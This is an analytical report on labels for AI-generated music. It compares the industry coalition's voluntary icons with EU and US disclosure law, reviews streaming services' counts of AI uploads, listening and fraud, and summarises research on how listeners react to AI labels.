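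Article 50 has no exception for consent, so a team that made a new record the way Randy Travis's producers made his would probably have to disclose the AI voice even if the singer approved. It is unclear which of the coalition's icons fits such a record, but this matters less under Article 50 than under the coalition's own definitions, because either icon would show listeners that AI was involved. Disclosure doesn't make an unauthorised clone lawful, since the deployer must still respect the singer's rights over their voice.

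#### Dates and fines

*Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes "a turbulent few months" before the rules took effect. A voluntary code of practice on marking and disclosure came out on 10 June. The European Union adopted a regulation amending the AI Act on 8 July, two days before the coalition's announcement, and the final guidelines followed on 20 July.

That regulation deferred part of Article 50 by giving providers whose generative AI systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The deferral presumably covered most of the music generators in use that summer. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that it has now expired. The regulation did not defer the duty to disclose deep fakes. Neither duty is retroactive, so AI songs that people generated before August can stay unmarked.

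A provider or deployer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The rules require the files of nearly all AI-generated songs to be marked from now on, but they require listeners to be told only about deep fakes. Hypebot's *The Era of Unlabeled AI Content in Europe Is Ending* (2026) could therefore mislead readers about music when it describes the rules as requiring labels on "many forms of AI-generated content".

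### The AI Labeling Act of 2026

Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner announced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) on 25 June 2026. The bill would place most of its duties on AI companies. Providers would have to attach a clear disclosure to the AI-generated content itself, along with machine-readable data identifying the AI system, its version, and the date and time of creation. They would also have to make sure that users and platforms could detect such content.

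Large online platforms would then have to show users which content carries such a disclosure, and could not remove the disclosure. The bill applies to platforms that are mainly for sharing content between users or searching for it, and that have either at least 10 million monthly users or subscribers in the United States or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue. YouTube would almost certainly qualify. Spotify is large enough, but its lawyers could argue that it isn't mainly that kind of platform because most of its music comes from distributors.

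Two conditions trigger disclosure:

- The use of AI materially changes the meaning or significance that a reasonable person would find in the content.
- A reasonable person would believe that nobody used generative AI to make it.

A convincing AI song easily meets the second condition, because listeners mostly can't recognise AI music. The first condition is harder to apply to music. An AI-generated lead vocal probably changes a song's significance, but it is hard to say whether AI backing vocals do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could exempt minor uses.

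The FTC would treat a failure to disclose as an unfair or deceptive practice. The bill also has separate penalties for falsifying or removing disclosures, with damages of up to $25,000 per violation and up to three times as much for repeat offenders. A music distributor might be liable if it knowingly profited from helping to hide a track's AI origin, or if it put a false AI disclosure on a human recording.

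The bill is not law. According to the official U.S. Senate record, the senators introduced it on 24 June, a day before they announced it, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The coalition's labels differ from both laws on the main points:

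| | Coalition's labels | EU: AI-made audio | EU: deep fakes | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Nobody; artists, record companies and distributors may | Providers of AI systems | Professional users of AI systems | AI providers and large platforms |
| What triggers it | AI made the main creative elements, or some expressive ones | AI generated or substantially altered the audio | Audio resembles a real or plausible subject and falsely seems authentic | AI changes the meaning, and a reasonable person would not suspect AI |
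| Form | Icon on the track | Mark that software can read | Disclosure that people can see or hear | Clear disclosure and machine-readable data |
| Penalty | None announced | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | FTC enforcement, plus damages for falsified or stripped disclosures |

### How far the laws explain the labels

The EU's deep fake rule gave record companies a reason to want a shared icon. A record company that releases a cloned voice has to make sure listeners know about it, but it doesn't control what streaming services display. The European Commission expects deployers in complicated distribution chains to handle this through measures such as contracts with their distribution partners or interface design. A common icon, with metadata to carry it from company to company, would be much easier than separate arrangements with every service.

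The final guidelines came out ten days after the coalition's announcement, but the Commission had already consulted on a draft. The music publishers' body IMPF (2026), which isn't one of the eight, responded in June, so at least part of the music industry was following the details before the labels appeared.

The law explains much less about the labels' content. The coalition's labels depend on who performed the lead vocal and the main instruments, whereas a system built for Article 50 would depend on whether a recording resembles a real person and might deceive someone. Knowing who performed those parts does little to establish whether a track is a deep fake. An instrumental made from a prompt gets the AI-Generated label whether or not anyone would mistake it for a human performance. The icons also can't fulfil the duty to mark AI audio, because that duty falls on AI companies and requires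 a mark that software can read.

The coalition had no labels ready for 2 August either, so it would have left itself very little time if its main aim had been to comply with Article 50. The Human Artistry Campaign had also called for labelling in March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The approaching deadline may well have helped the eight organisations agree on a date, but some of them would have wanted labels anyway.

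The coalition may have been trying to avoid stricter rules. Voluntary labels came too late to prevent Article 50 in Europe, although they might discourage further laws there. They have a better chance of preventing legislation in the United States, where Congress has not passed the AI Labeling Act. Senator Mark Warner said in his office's announcement, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), that jurisdictions around the world were adopting labelling rules and that it was time for the United States "to catch up".

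SAG-AFTRA, a member of the coalition, supports the bill, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), so it is unlikely to have backed the labels to stop it. IMPALA hoped to keep regulation to a minimum, but not specifically through labels. None of these sources shows that the coalition launched the labels to prevent legislation.

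### The Parental Advisory sticker

The suspicion is still reasonable, because a voluntary label, the Parental Advisory sticker for explicit lyrics, has helped the American record industry avoid legislation before. RIAA was central to that scheme too.

In 1985 a group of women with close ties to Washington politics founded the Parents Music Resource Center (PMRC). One of them, Tipper Gore, the wife of Senator Al Gore, had objected to a Prince song on an album she bought for her daughter. The PMRC wanted ratings for records, with separate marks for sex, violence, drugs or alcohol, and the occult. On 19 September that year, the Senate Commerce Committee, which now has the AI Labeling Act before it, held a hearing on the subject. Its chairman, John Danforth, said the purpose was not to promote legislation. The musicians Frank Zappa, John Denver and Dee Snider testified against the PMRC's proposals.

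The RIAA had already offered a single general warning in place of the detailed ratings. On 1 November it agreed with the PMRC and the National PTA, the American parents' and teachers' association, that participating record companies would either put a warning on albums with explicit lyrics or print the lyrics on the sleeve.

Critics at the time suspected another motive. Zappa told the senators that record companies were giving way because they wanted Congress to approve a levy on blank cassettes to compensate them for home taping. Congress was considering such a levy, which made his accusation plausible but didn't prove that anyone had made a bargain.

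The early warnings varied from company to company, and by 1990 lawmakers in a number of American states were proposing to make them compulsory. RIAA introduced the standard black-and-white Parental Advisory logo that year, and sponsors of several state bills then dropped their proposals. This is the closest precedent for the idea that voluntary labels can prevent a law. It shows that the tactic can work and that RIAA had reason to know this, but it is not evidence of what RIAA intended in 2026.

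Record companies, usually together with the artist, decide which releases need the logo. RIAA publishes guidelines but doesn't listen to each record and rule on it. Record companies and distributors also supply the "explicit" marker used on streaming services, along with the rest of a track's metadata. The coalition has chosen the same approach for its AI labels, one that its members have used for decades.

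#### What the sticker did

Opponents of the sticker feared that it would attract teenagers to the records it was meant to warn them about. In an experiment that Peter Christenson published in 1992, middle-school pupils evaluated music with and without the warning, and they tended to like it slightly less with the warning. The study was small and covered only young adolescents, so it offers little evidence about older fans, some of whom may have seen the sticker as a recommendation.

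The sticker did little by itself to keep records away from children. When the FTC sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops in 2000, they were able to buy stickered recordings in 85% of attempts. By 2012 the figure had fallen to 47%. The logo had hardly changed, so the drop probably came from how shops treated it.

The effect on sales is harder to measure, because stickered albums differ from other albums in genre, audience and promotion. The sticker only informed buyers until Walmart refused to stock albums that carried it, which gave record companies a strong reason to release edited versions. Streaming services could make the AI labels matter as much if they used them to decide what to recommend or pay for, though the coalition did not propose this in July.

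#### Where the comparison fails

Self-declaration worked tolerably well for swearing because anyone could check it. A parent who doubts a missing Parental Advisory sticker can play the record or read the lyrics, though people may disagree about whether a word is offensive. If a musician leaves the AI label off a track with an AI-generated guitar part, most listeners will have no way of knowing, and perhaps only the people who were in the studio could say.

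The EU's marking rule could help streaming services catch false declarations. If a music generator watermarks its output, a service could look for the watermark and compare it with what the distributor declared, without having to trust the musician or guess from the sound. This would work only if the watermark survived mixing and editing, and it wouldn't help with songs generated before the rule applied or with tools whose makers ignore it.

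## Counts from streaming services: AI uploads, listening and fraud

Some streaming services already have their own counts of fully AI-generated tracks, because they can detect these tracks without relying on a watermark or a distributor's declaration. Claims of a "flood" of AI music are based largely on these counts, including the two that the coalition cited in July. But the counts are of uploads, so they are little guide to how much people listen to AI music. On its busiest days, Deezer now receives more AI tracks than all other new tracks. AI music still accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, which judged most of its AI streams in 2025 to be fake.

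### How many AI tracks arrive

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published the longest series of figures. When it introduced its detector in January 2025, it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. That was roughly 10% of new music, and the share reached 18% by April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Value The Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*, a repost of an Associated Press report, puts that 18% at about 20,000 tracks a day.

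The September 2025 figure comes from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), and the November figure from another Deezer release (2025). The January 2026 figure comes from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the April figure from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

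| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks | All other new tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | |

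The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate, because Deezer rounds its numbers. Even so, the number of other tracks has hardly changed, while the number of AI tracks has risen ninefold. AI music seems to have added to the usual supply of new music without replacing much of it.

Deezer announced the June figure on 21 July in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In the notes to the release, Deezer wrote that AI tracks exceed 50% of deliveries "on peak days", and StereoNET reported it that way. The Next Web took the announcement to mean that AI songs made up more than half of all uploads that month. The 90,000 AI tracks a day is an average for June. If other uploads stayed near April's 95,000 a day, the average AI share in June was about 49%, so The Next Web's reading is probably only slightly wrong. Deezer published the 50% figure 11 days after the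 coalition announced its labels, so it can't be one of the figures in the coalition's press release.

Deezer's October release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), again gives a figure of nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day. Growth may have stopped over the summer, or Deezer may have reused the July number, since the sentence is almost identical to July's. The release also says Deezer detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, which is more than the daily figures add up to. Deezer detected 13.4 million in 2025, and even 90,000 a day from January to August 2026 would bring the total to only about 35 million. Perhaps an improved detector later found AI tracks already in the catalogue.

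#### What the detector can and can't count

Deezer's detector looks for artefacts, which are small, usually inaudible patterns that generative models leave in audio. Each model leaves different ones, so Deezer can often tell which tool made a track. Deezer says it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At current volumes, that means roughly 180 missed tracks and fewer than ten false alarms a day, far too few to affect the totals.

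These error rates may not cover music from every generator. Deezer designed the detector for the most widely used ones, such as Suno and Udio, and can add others once it has examples to train on. Deezer says the detector is getting better at recognising music from generators it wasn't trained on, but music from a new generator could still be undercounted for a while.

The count also leaves out human recordings that contain some AI. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that AI-assisted tracks remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). Deezer's figures are therefore no basis for estimating how many recordings would qualify for the coalition's AI-Assisted label.

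Deezer licenses its detection technology to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise large numbers. But Apple Music and Tidal, which use other detectors, have reported similar shares.

#### Apple Music, Tidal and Spotify

Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in an interview published in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI". AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* reports him saying that Apple had built its own technology to identify such tracks and the AI model behind each one. His figure is for a single point in time, so it can't show a trend, but it is close to Deezer's 44% for the same month.

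In the same Billboard interview, Schusser said that "every label in the world is delivering AI", which TechRadar used as the title of its article. By "label" he meant record companies. Taken literally, his remark includes the members of the coalition's own trade associations, though it doesn't show how much AI music any of them delivers or whether it is wholly synthetic. It does suggest that the uploads don't come only from outside the record business.

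Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, published its figures on 24 November 2026, when it announced that it would remove wholly AI-generated music. It had identified 43% of the tracks delivered over the previous 90 days as wholly AI-generated, according to Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*. On 6 November the share exceeded 60%. The 43% figure is more useful because it covers three months, whereas a single day's share can be high because one distributor sent a large batch.

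Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French research institute, and the firm's chief executive has said the detector's false alarm rate is below 0.02%, according to Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*. Tidal expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day. If those are 43% of its deliveries, it receives about 190,000 new tracks a day, close to the roughly 185,000 that Deezer's June figures imply. The similarity makes sense because distributors commonly send the same release to many services, and it suggests that two different detectors are finding much the same music.

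About 27 million tracks on Tidal, or 6.3% of its catalogue, carried the service's AI tag in November. Tidal's music lead said the company would delete 29 million tracks, while *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) gives roughly 27 million. Tracks that arrive before Tidal finishes the removals could account for some of the difference.

Boles adds that Tidal attributed 94% of the tagged tracks to Suno, the company that Universal and Sony are suing. Suno's real share may be somewhat lower, since a detector is likely to be best at recognising music from tools its makers know. If the figure is even roughly right, Suno's product made most of the AI music that worries the coalition's members.

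Spotify's best-known numbers are counts of tracks, not shares of uploads, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages from Deezer, Apple Music and Tidal. In October 2026, Spotify said it had dropped more than 50 million "AI slop and spam" tracks from recommendations over the past year, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*. It had also removed more than 75 million spam tracks entirely. Giella describes these 75 million as AI tracks, but McNeal calls them spam, which people can make without AI.

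All these services count tracks, and one person with a music generator can make thousands of them. The figures therefore don't show how many people upload AI music.

### How much of it people hear

Fully AI-generated music receives between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer. In April, Schusser put its share of listening on Apple Music below 0.5%, which TechRadar misreported as a share of users. Apple Music's open letter of 20 May put the share less precisely, at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*.

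On Tidal, 96% of the tagged tracks had no streams in the three months before the announcement. The other 4%, about a million AI tracks, were played at least once.

The services influence these figures themselves, so the figures alone can't show whether people want AI music. Deezer attributes its low share to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. A listener there has to search for an AI song, follow a link to it or already have it saved. Nobody can tell from these figures what the share would be if Deezer recommended AI songs like any others.

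The share is also rising. The AP report on Value The Markets put AI music at about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in June 2025, so even the bottom of the current range is twice that. Barmack writes in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that streaming services are betting that listening may not stay low.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought from other services. This is compatible with a share of listening below 1%, because one song is enough to put someone in the 57%. If only 0.4% of the songs people save were AI-generated and these were spread at random, a person with 200 saved songs would have a 55% chance of having at least one. The finding shows that AI music has reached many real listeners, though people who switch to Deezer may not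 be typical, and some may have chosen it because of its stance on AI.

### Streaming fraud

Deezer found that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its entire catalogue.

Generative AI makes it almost free to produce tracks for bots to play. With many tracks, a fraudster can spread the plays so thinly that no single track attracts attention.

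If 85% of AI streams on Deezer are still fraudulent, only 15% come from genuine listeners. That would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, about the same as Apple Music's figure of under 0.5%. But the fraud rate was given as "up to" 85%, and if it is usually lower, genuine listening is higher.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much streaming fraud involves AI music. Fake streams on AI tracks would make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams. Since 8% of all streams were fraudulent, AI tracks would account for roughly a tenth to a third of the fraud. The true share in 2025 was probably near or below the bottom of this range, because AI music had only about 0.5% of streams in the middle of that year. So most fake streams on Deezer went to tracks that it had not identified as fully AI-generated, and a perfect AI label on every recording would not have exposed them.

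Deezer also concludes that the "primary purpose" of uploading AI tracks is fraud, and The Next Web writes that most AI tracks exist for that purpose. This doesn't follow from the 85%, which is a share of streams. A few people running bots could generate most streams of AI music while other users upload most of the tracks. Tidal's figure also casts doubt on Deezer's conclusion, because a track with no plays earns no money.

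An unplayed track can still be part of a fraud. A distributor can send one upload to dozens of services, so a fraudster who runs bots only on Spotify would leave unplayed copies on Tidal. Some of the unplayed tracks are surely such copies, and others are probably hobbyists' songs that nobody found. The published figures don't show how many there are of each.

### What AI streams cost other musicians

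How much human artists lose depends on how a service pays. In a pro-rata pool, the service puts part of its revenue into one pot and divides it according to each recording's share of all streams. A subscriber's money therefore doesn't go only to the artists they play, and each extra stream of one recording slightly reduces the value of every other stream.

If a service has a pool of €1,000,000 and 100 million streams in a month, each stream earns one cent. AI tracks with 2% of the streams, the middle of Deezer's range, would earn €20,000.

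Now suppose the service finds that 85% of the AI streams are fake and removes them. That leaves 300,000 of the 2 million AI streams, and the total falls from 100 million to 98.3 million. AI tracks then have about 0.305% of the streams and receive about €3,050. The other €16,950 goes to everyone else.

| | Paid AI streams | All paid streams | AI tracks receive | An artist with 1 million streams receives |
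|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI music | 0 | 98 million | €0 | €10,204 |
| AI music, all streams paid | 2 million | 100 million | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| AI music, fake streams removed | 300,000 | 98.3 million | About €3,050 | €10,173 |

The artist in the last column loses €204 a month to AI music if the service pays for every stream, and €31 if it removes the fake ones. With a 1% share, the low end of Deezer's range, AI tracks would receive about €1,510 after the service removed the fake streams. With a 3% share, the high end, they would receive about €4,620.

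The calculation assumes that:

- the pool is fixed, so AI music neither attracts subscribers nor drives them away
- every stream counts equally
- the service catches all the fake AI streams, and they make up exactly 85% of the total
- nobody fakes streams of human recordings
- people play human music just as much as they would if there were no AI music

The last assumption may understate the cost. If a café owner replaces a jazz playlist with an AI-generated one, the jazz musicians lose those streams, and their remaining streams are each worth slightly less. Assuming that the service catches every fake stream may also understate the cost, because undetected fakes keep their share of the money.

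Deezer confirms that it takes fraudulent streams out of the royalty pool, which is the most important step. It describes the overall effect on human artists' royalties as minimal. The example is still not an estimate of what Deezer pays, because Deezer's payment model has different rules. Tidal stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated tracks in June, so the AI share of its pool should already be close to zero.

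### Which of the record companies' concerns the figures support

For now, the figures only weakly support IMPALA's concern about "AI dilution" of royalties. AI music takes perhaps 0.3% of the royalty pool at a service that removes fake streams, and at most a few percent at a service that removes none. Losing a few percent would still matter to a small record company with thin margins, and the majors would lose more money because they have the most streams.

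Deezer cites a forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. "At risk" means that creators could lose this money, not that the study predicts they will. CISAC's members represent songwriters and other authors, so the forecast doesn't measure what record companies could lose.

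The forecast and the pool example aren't directly comparable, because creators could also lose income outside streaming. For a sense of scale, though, AI tracks would need 25 million of every 100 million paid streams to take a quarter of a pro-rata pool, about 80 times their share in the example after the service removes fraud.

IMPALA has much stronger evidence for its concern about fraud. The difference between 85% and 8% is too large to explain by small errors in detection, and the figures cover streams that Deezer has already examined. But a service that detects fake streams can withhold the money from the people who made them. Fraud costs record companies most on services that are bad at detecting it, and those services have no reliable figures to publish.

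The independents also worry that listeners won't find their artists. Tidal raised a similar concern in November, promising musicians that their work wouldn't be "buried under tracks no one asked for". Half of all new tracks is a lot of AI music for anyone who has to sort through new releases, including the services' own editors and software. But if 96% of AI tracks have no plays, AI music isn't taking many plays from human artists. It could more plausibly crowd them out in search results, or on services that recommend AI songs freely. To measure that, a service would have to publish how often it shows someone an AI track in place of a human one, which none of these counts includes.

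WIN's principles and SAG-AFTRA's launch statement both object to AI that imitates artists. Tidal has removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists by using their names. That is equal to only about a quarter of one percent of its 27 million tagged tracks, but even one fake song on a singer's page can mislead fans who went looking for that singer. The count covers only the use of artists' names, so it wouldn't include a cloned voice under an invented name.

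Self-declared labels are a poor defence against imitation or fraud because they depend on uploaders being honest. Someone who uploads a fake song under a real singer's name, or runs bots to collect royalties, has no reason to tell the distributor that the track is AI-Generated. Dishonest uploaders cause most of the measurable harm in these figures.

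## Surveys and experiments on whether listeners want labels and how they react

The coalition's main argument for the labels was that fans want to know about AI in their music. Surveys support this, with about four in five people saying that wholly AI-generated music should carry a label. In experiments, however, many listeners also think less of music once they believe AI made it. If the coalition's labels have that effect, they will help the people who sell and perform human recordings as well as inform fans.

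### The Deezer/Ipsos survey

In its first report on the labels, Music Business Worldwide cited a survey that Deezer had paid the polling company Ipsos to run. Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online, from 6 to 10 October 2025, in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. It used quotas to make the samples nationally representative.

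Respondents first listened to three tracks and decided whether each was fully AI-generated. All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two came from AI software, and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Wendel reports in Deezer's announcement of the results that 97% failed.

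This doesn't mean that only 3% of people can recognise AI music. Random guessing would get all three tracks right 12.5% of the time. If passing required three correct answers, respondents did worse than chance, unless many answered "don't know". They may have shared a wrong idea of what AI music sounds like. The test also used only three rock clips, so it doesn't show how well people would do with other genres.

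When Ipsos then asked about labels, 80% of all respondents agreed that "100% AI-generated music should be clearly labeled to listeners". Among the 6,791 who used streaming services, 73% said they would like to know if a service was recommending such music to them. Another 22% said no and 5% were unsure, according to *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026) by the entertainment data company Luminate.

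The order of the questions may have raised these figures. Respondents had just learned how they did in the listening test, and 52% felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell the difference. People who feel that way are likely to want help. But the test had also shown them how well they could recognise AI music, so their answers may be better informed than those of people who assume they can hear it.

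The wording matters more for the coalition because Ipsos asked about "100%" AI music, while the coalition's AI-Generated label also covers a song with a human singer and one key part made by AI. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that people want a label on that song, or on one with AI backing vocals. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was the only streaming service tagging fully AI-generated tracks at the time.

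### Who paid for the other surveys

Surveys with other sponsors found similar support for labelling. BPI, the British record companies' association, ran one with the research firm AudienceNet and describes it in *New survey reveals UK fans want greater transparency over AI generated music* (2025). Official Charts' *UK listeners want greater transparency and restrictions with AI-generated music* gives the detailed figures. Interspace Music's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026* (2026) reports on another survey, which YouGov carried out for Koda, TONO and Teosto, organisations that collect royalties for Nordic songwriters and composers.

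Outside the music industry, Meltwater and YouGov (2026) surveyed attitudes to AI-generated video, audio, images and text. Meltwater sells media and consumer data to brands. Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) reports the survey's result on disclosure.

| Who was behind it | Whom they asked | What should carry a label or disclosure | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, with Ipsos | 9,000 adults in eight countries | Fully AI-generated music | 80% |
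| BPI, with AudienceNet | About 1,750 UK music consumers | Music made solely by AI | 81.5% |
| Koda, TONO and Teosto, with YouGov | Nordic consumers | AI-generated music on streaming services | 77% |
| Meltwater, with YouGov | Nearly 10,000 people in seven markets | AI-generated content in general | 86% |

In the Nordic survey, support for labels rose from 58% in 2024 to 77% in 2026, while the share of consumers who use AI themselves rose from 20% to 66%. Wider use of AI evidently didn't make people stop caring about disclosure.

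IFPI's own consumer research is mainly about AI companies' use of creative works rather than labels. *IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (Wieduwilt, 2026) describes a survey IFPI ran in November 2025 of about 10,000 people in the UK, France, Brazil, South Korea and India, in which 69% opposed AI companies using creative works without permission or payment. Support for government transparency rules on AI training data ranged from 63% in South Korea to 70% in India, but someone can want AI companies to reveal their training data without wanting an icon beside a song. These results support the record companies' demand for licences, which the labels don't address, better than they support the labels.

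### What a stated preference can prove

Survey respondents can agree that music should carry a label without giving anything up. Their agreement shows that the idea is popular, but not that people would look at the label or choose different songs because of it.

People can also be inconsistent when they predict their own behaviour. In the Deezer survey, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. These figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of users said both.

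An experiment with fiction found that what people say about AI work can differ from how they behave. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people part of a short story with either a human or an AI label, and measured how much money or work they would offer to read the rest. The researchers report in an article published by Stuff (2025) that people spent just as long reading the story when it had the AI label. Yet almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI version. People may react differently to songs, but the result is a reason not to use survey answers to predict streaming.

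Survey respondents are more divided on how they would feel about an AI song than on labels. The most reliable sample is in Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses and is not backed by a music company. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults to imagine learning that AI had made a song they liked. Of these, 38% said they would like the song less and 58% said it wouldn't change their opinion. Among adults under 30, 53% said they would like it less, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over.

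In Australia, 46% of 1,351 adults said they would enjoy a song less if AI had helped to make it, and 10% said they would enjoy it more, according to Conjointly's *Nearly half of Australians would enjoy a song less* (2026). In Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), 44% of American respondents were less interested in such music and 24% were more interested. The less interested group was therefore larger by 20 percentage points, up from 13 in May 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

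Listeners can therefore want a label without wanting to avoid AI music. If Deezer's 80% and Pew's 58% applied to the same people, at least 38% of them would want a label and like the song just as much after reading it. The two surveys covered different populations, so this is only an illustration, but it fits Glazier's view that many fans don't mind AI music if someone tells them what it is.

### Experiments that change only the label

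Researchers can play people the same music under different labels instead of relying on predictions. If they assign the labels at random, any difference in the ratings must come from the label or from chance.

Two months before the coalition's announcement, the trade publication Music Business Worldwide covered one such experiment, by the psychologists Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Their paper, *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, examines whether people imagine a story while they listen to instrumental music. In the first study, 99 American adults heard six one-minute pieces by composers such as Beethoven and Debussy, which the researchers had rendered in music software so that they could pass as AI work. The more confident people were that a human had composed a piece, the more likely they were to imagine a story. This alone doesn't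 show that the belief came first, since imagining a vivid story may make a piece seem more human.

The second study showed that the AI label itself lowered listeners' engagement, whether or not it was true. A new group of 300 adults heard eight pieces, four by human composers and four by the AI program AIVA, with either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" on the screen. Participants imagined a story for 57% of the pieces with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label. They rated their engagement with the story at 3.42 out of 6 under the human label and 3.23 under the AI label, a small gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

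Wu and Holmes found signs that listeners attributed less intention to the music when they thought a machine had composed it. *Moral echoes*, a paper on whether a creator's morality and humanness affect responses to music, offers the related explanation that people respond to music partly through empathy with whoever made it.

However, Wu and Holmes labelled the composer, and the coalition's labels don't cover composition. *AI performer bias* (2024) tested reactions to performance, which is closer to what the labels cover. Listeners compared piano performances that they believed came from a human and from an AI, and liked the supposed AI performance less. This bias varied with their attitudes to AI but not with their musical expertise. When the researchers asked what differed, participants described differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics that didn't exist.

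#### Pop songs, dance music and willingness to pay

In *When Music is Made by AI* (2026), the economists Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement measured how much listeners enjoyed songs and how much they would pay for them. The 1,248 German-speaking participants, all regular listeners to pop or electronic dance music, heard human or AI songs with or without being told which. When they weren't told, they slightly preferred the AI songs but would pay the same for either kind. When they were told a song was AI-made, they liked it less and would pay less for it.

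The same researchers report in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) that pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. Their earlier experiment, which tested 425 people using only electronic dance music, found no effect of disclosure. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of similar research, reports that an AI label lowered liking for classical excerpts that sounded human but didn't consistently lower it for electronic music. Listeners may already expect machines in electronic music. In *AI composer bias* (2023), even without a label, they were more likely to attribute electronic excerpts to AI than classical ones.

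Some of the dislike disappears once people hear the music. Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe ran three experiments for *Liking Without Endorsing*, which the University of Dayton summarises in *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). When asked in general terms, 88% of people preferred human-made music. After listening for 60 seconds, they rated a song equally highly whether it was labelled as made by AI or by a human. But they were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse the song labelled as AI, for instance by replaying or sharing it. This may matter more to a record company than ratings do, because streaming services pay for plays.

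One experiment found a small advantage for the AI label. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 64 university students in Singapore heard eight pop choruses from Suno, half of them presented under a human composer's name. The students felt more happiness, interest, awe and energy when the label said AI, and showed no bias against it on the other measures. The sample was small and young, and all the songs were cheerful pop from one generator, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an AI label always puts listeners off. It is more surprising because Pew found that younger Americans are more hostile to AI songs.

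According to the review, most experiments in this field measure one short exposure. None of these results can show whether a listener who sees the same icon every day for two years would stop noticing it or learn to avoid it.

### What listeners infer from a missing label

Because the coalition proposed no icon for human-made music, fans will have to decide for themselves what a missing icon means.

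Many people seem to assume that the music they hear is made by humans. In YouGov's *Music poll results* (2026), 60% of 1,119 American adults said they had never listened to AI-generated music, and another 20% weren't sure. In the Deezer survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended AI music to them. Some of these people are surely right, but anyone who can't recognise AI music by ear could have heard it without knowing.

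Listeners are less likely to assume a human composer when someone raises the possibility of AI. In their first study, Wu and Holmes told people that each of six pieces came from either a computer or a human, then asked which they thought it was and how confident they were. Humans had composed all six, but the average answer was only about 5 on a scale from minus 100 (certainly a computer) to plus 100 (certainly a human).

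People may also decide that music is human because they like it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), one group of listeners compared AI and human pieces without labels. Of those who preferred the calm AI piece, 94.1% thought a human had composed it. For the upbeat AI piece, the figure was 63.2%.

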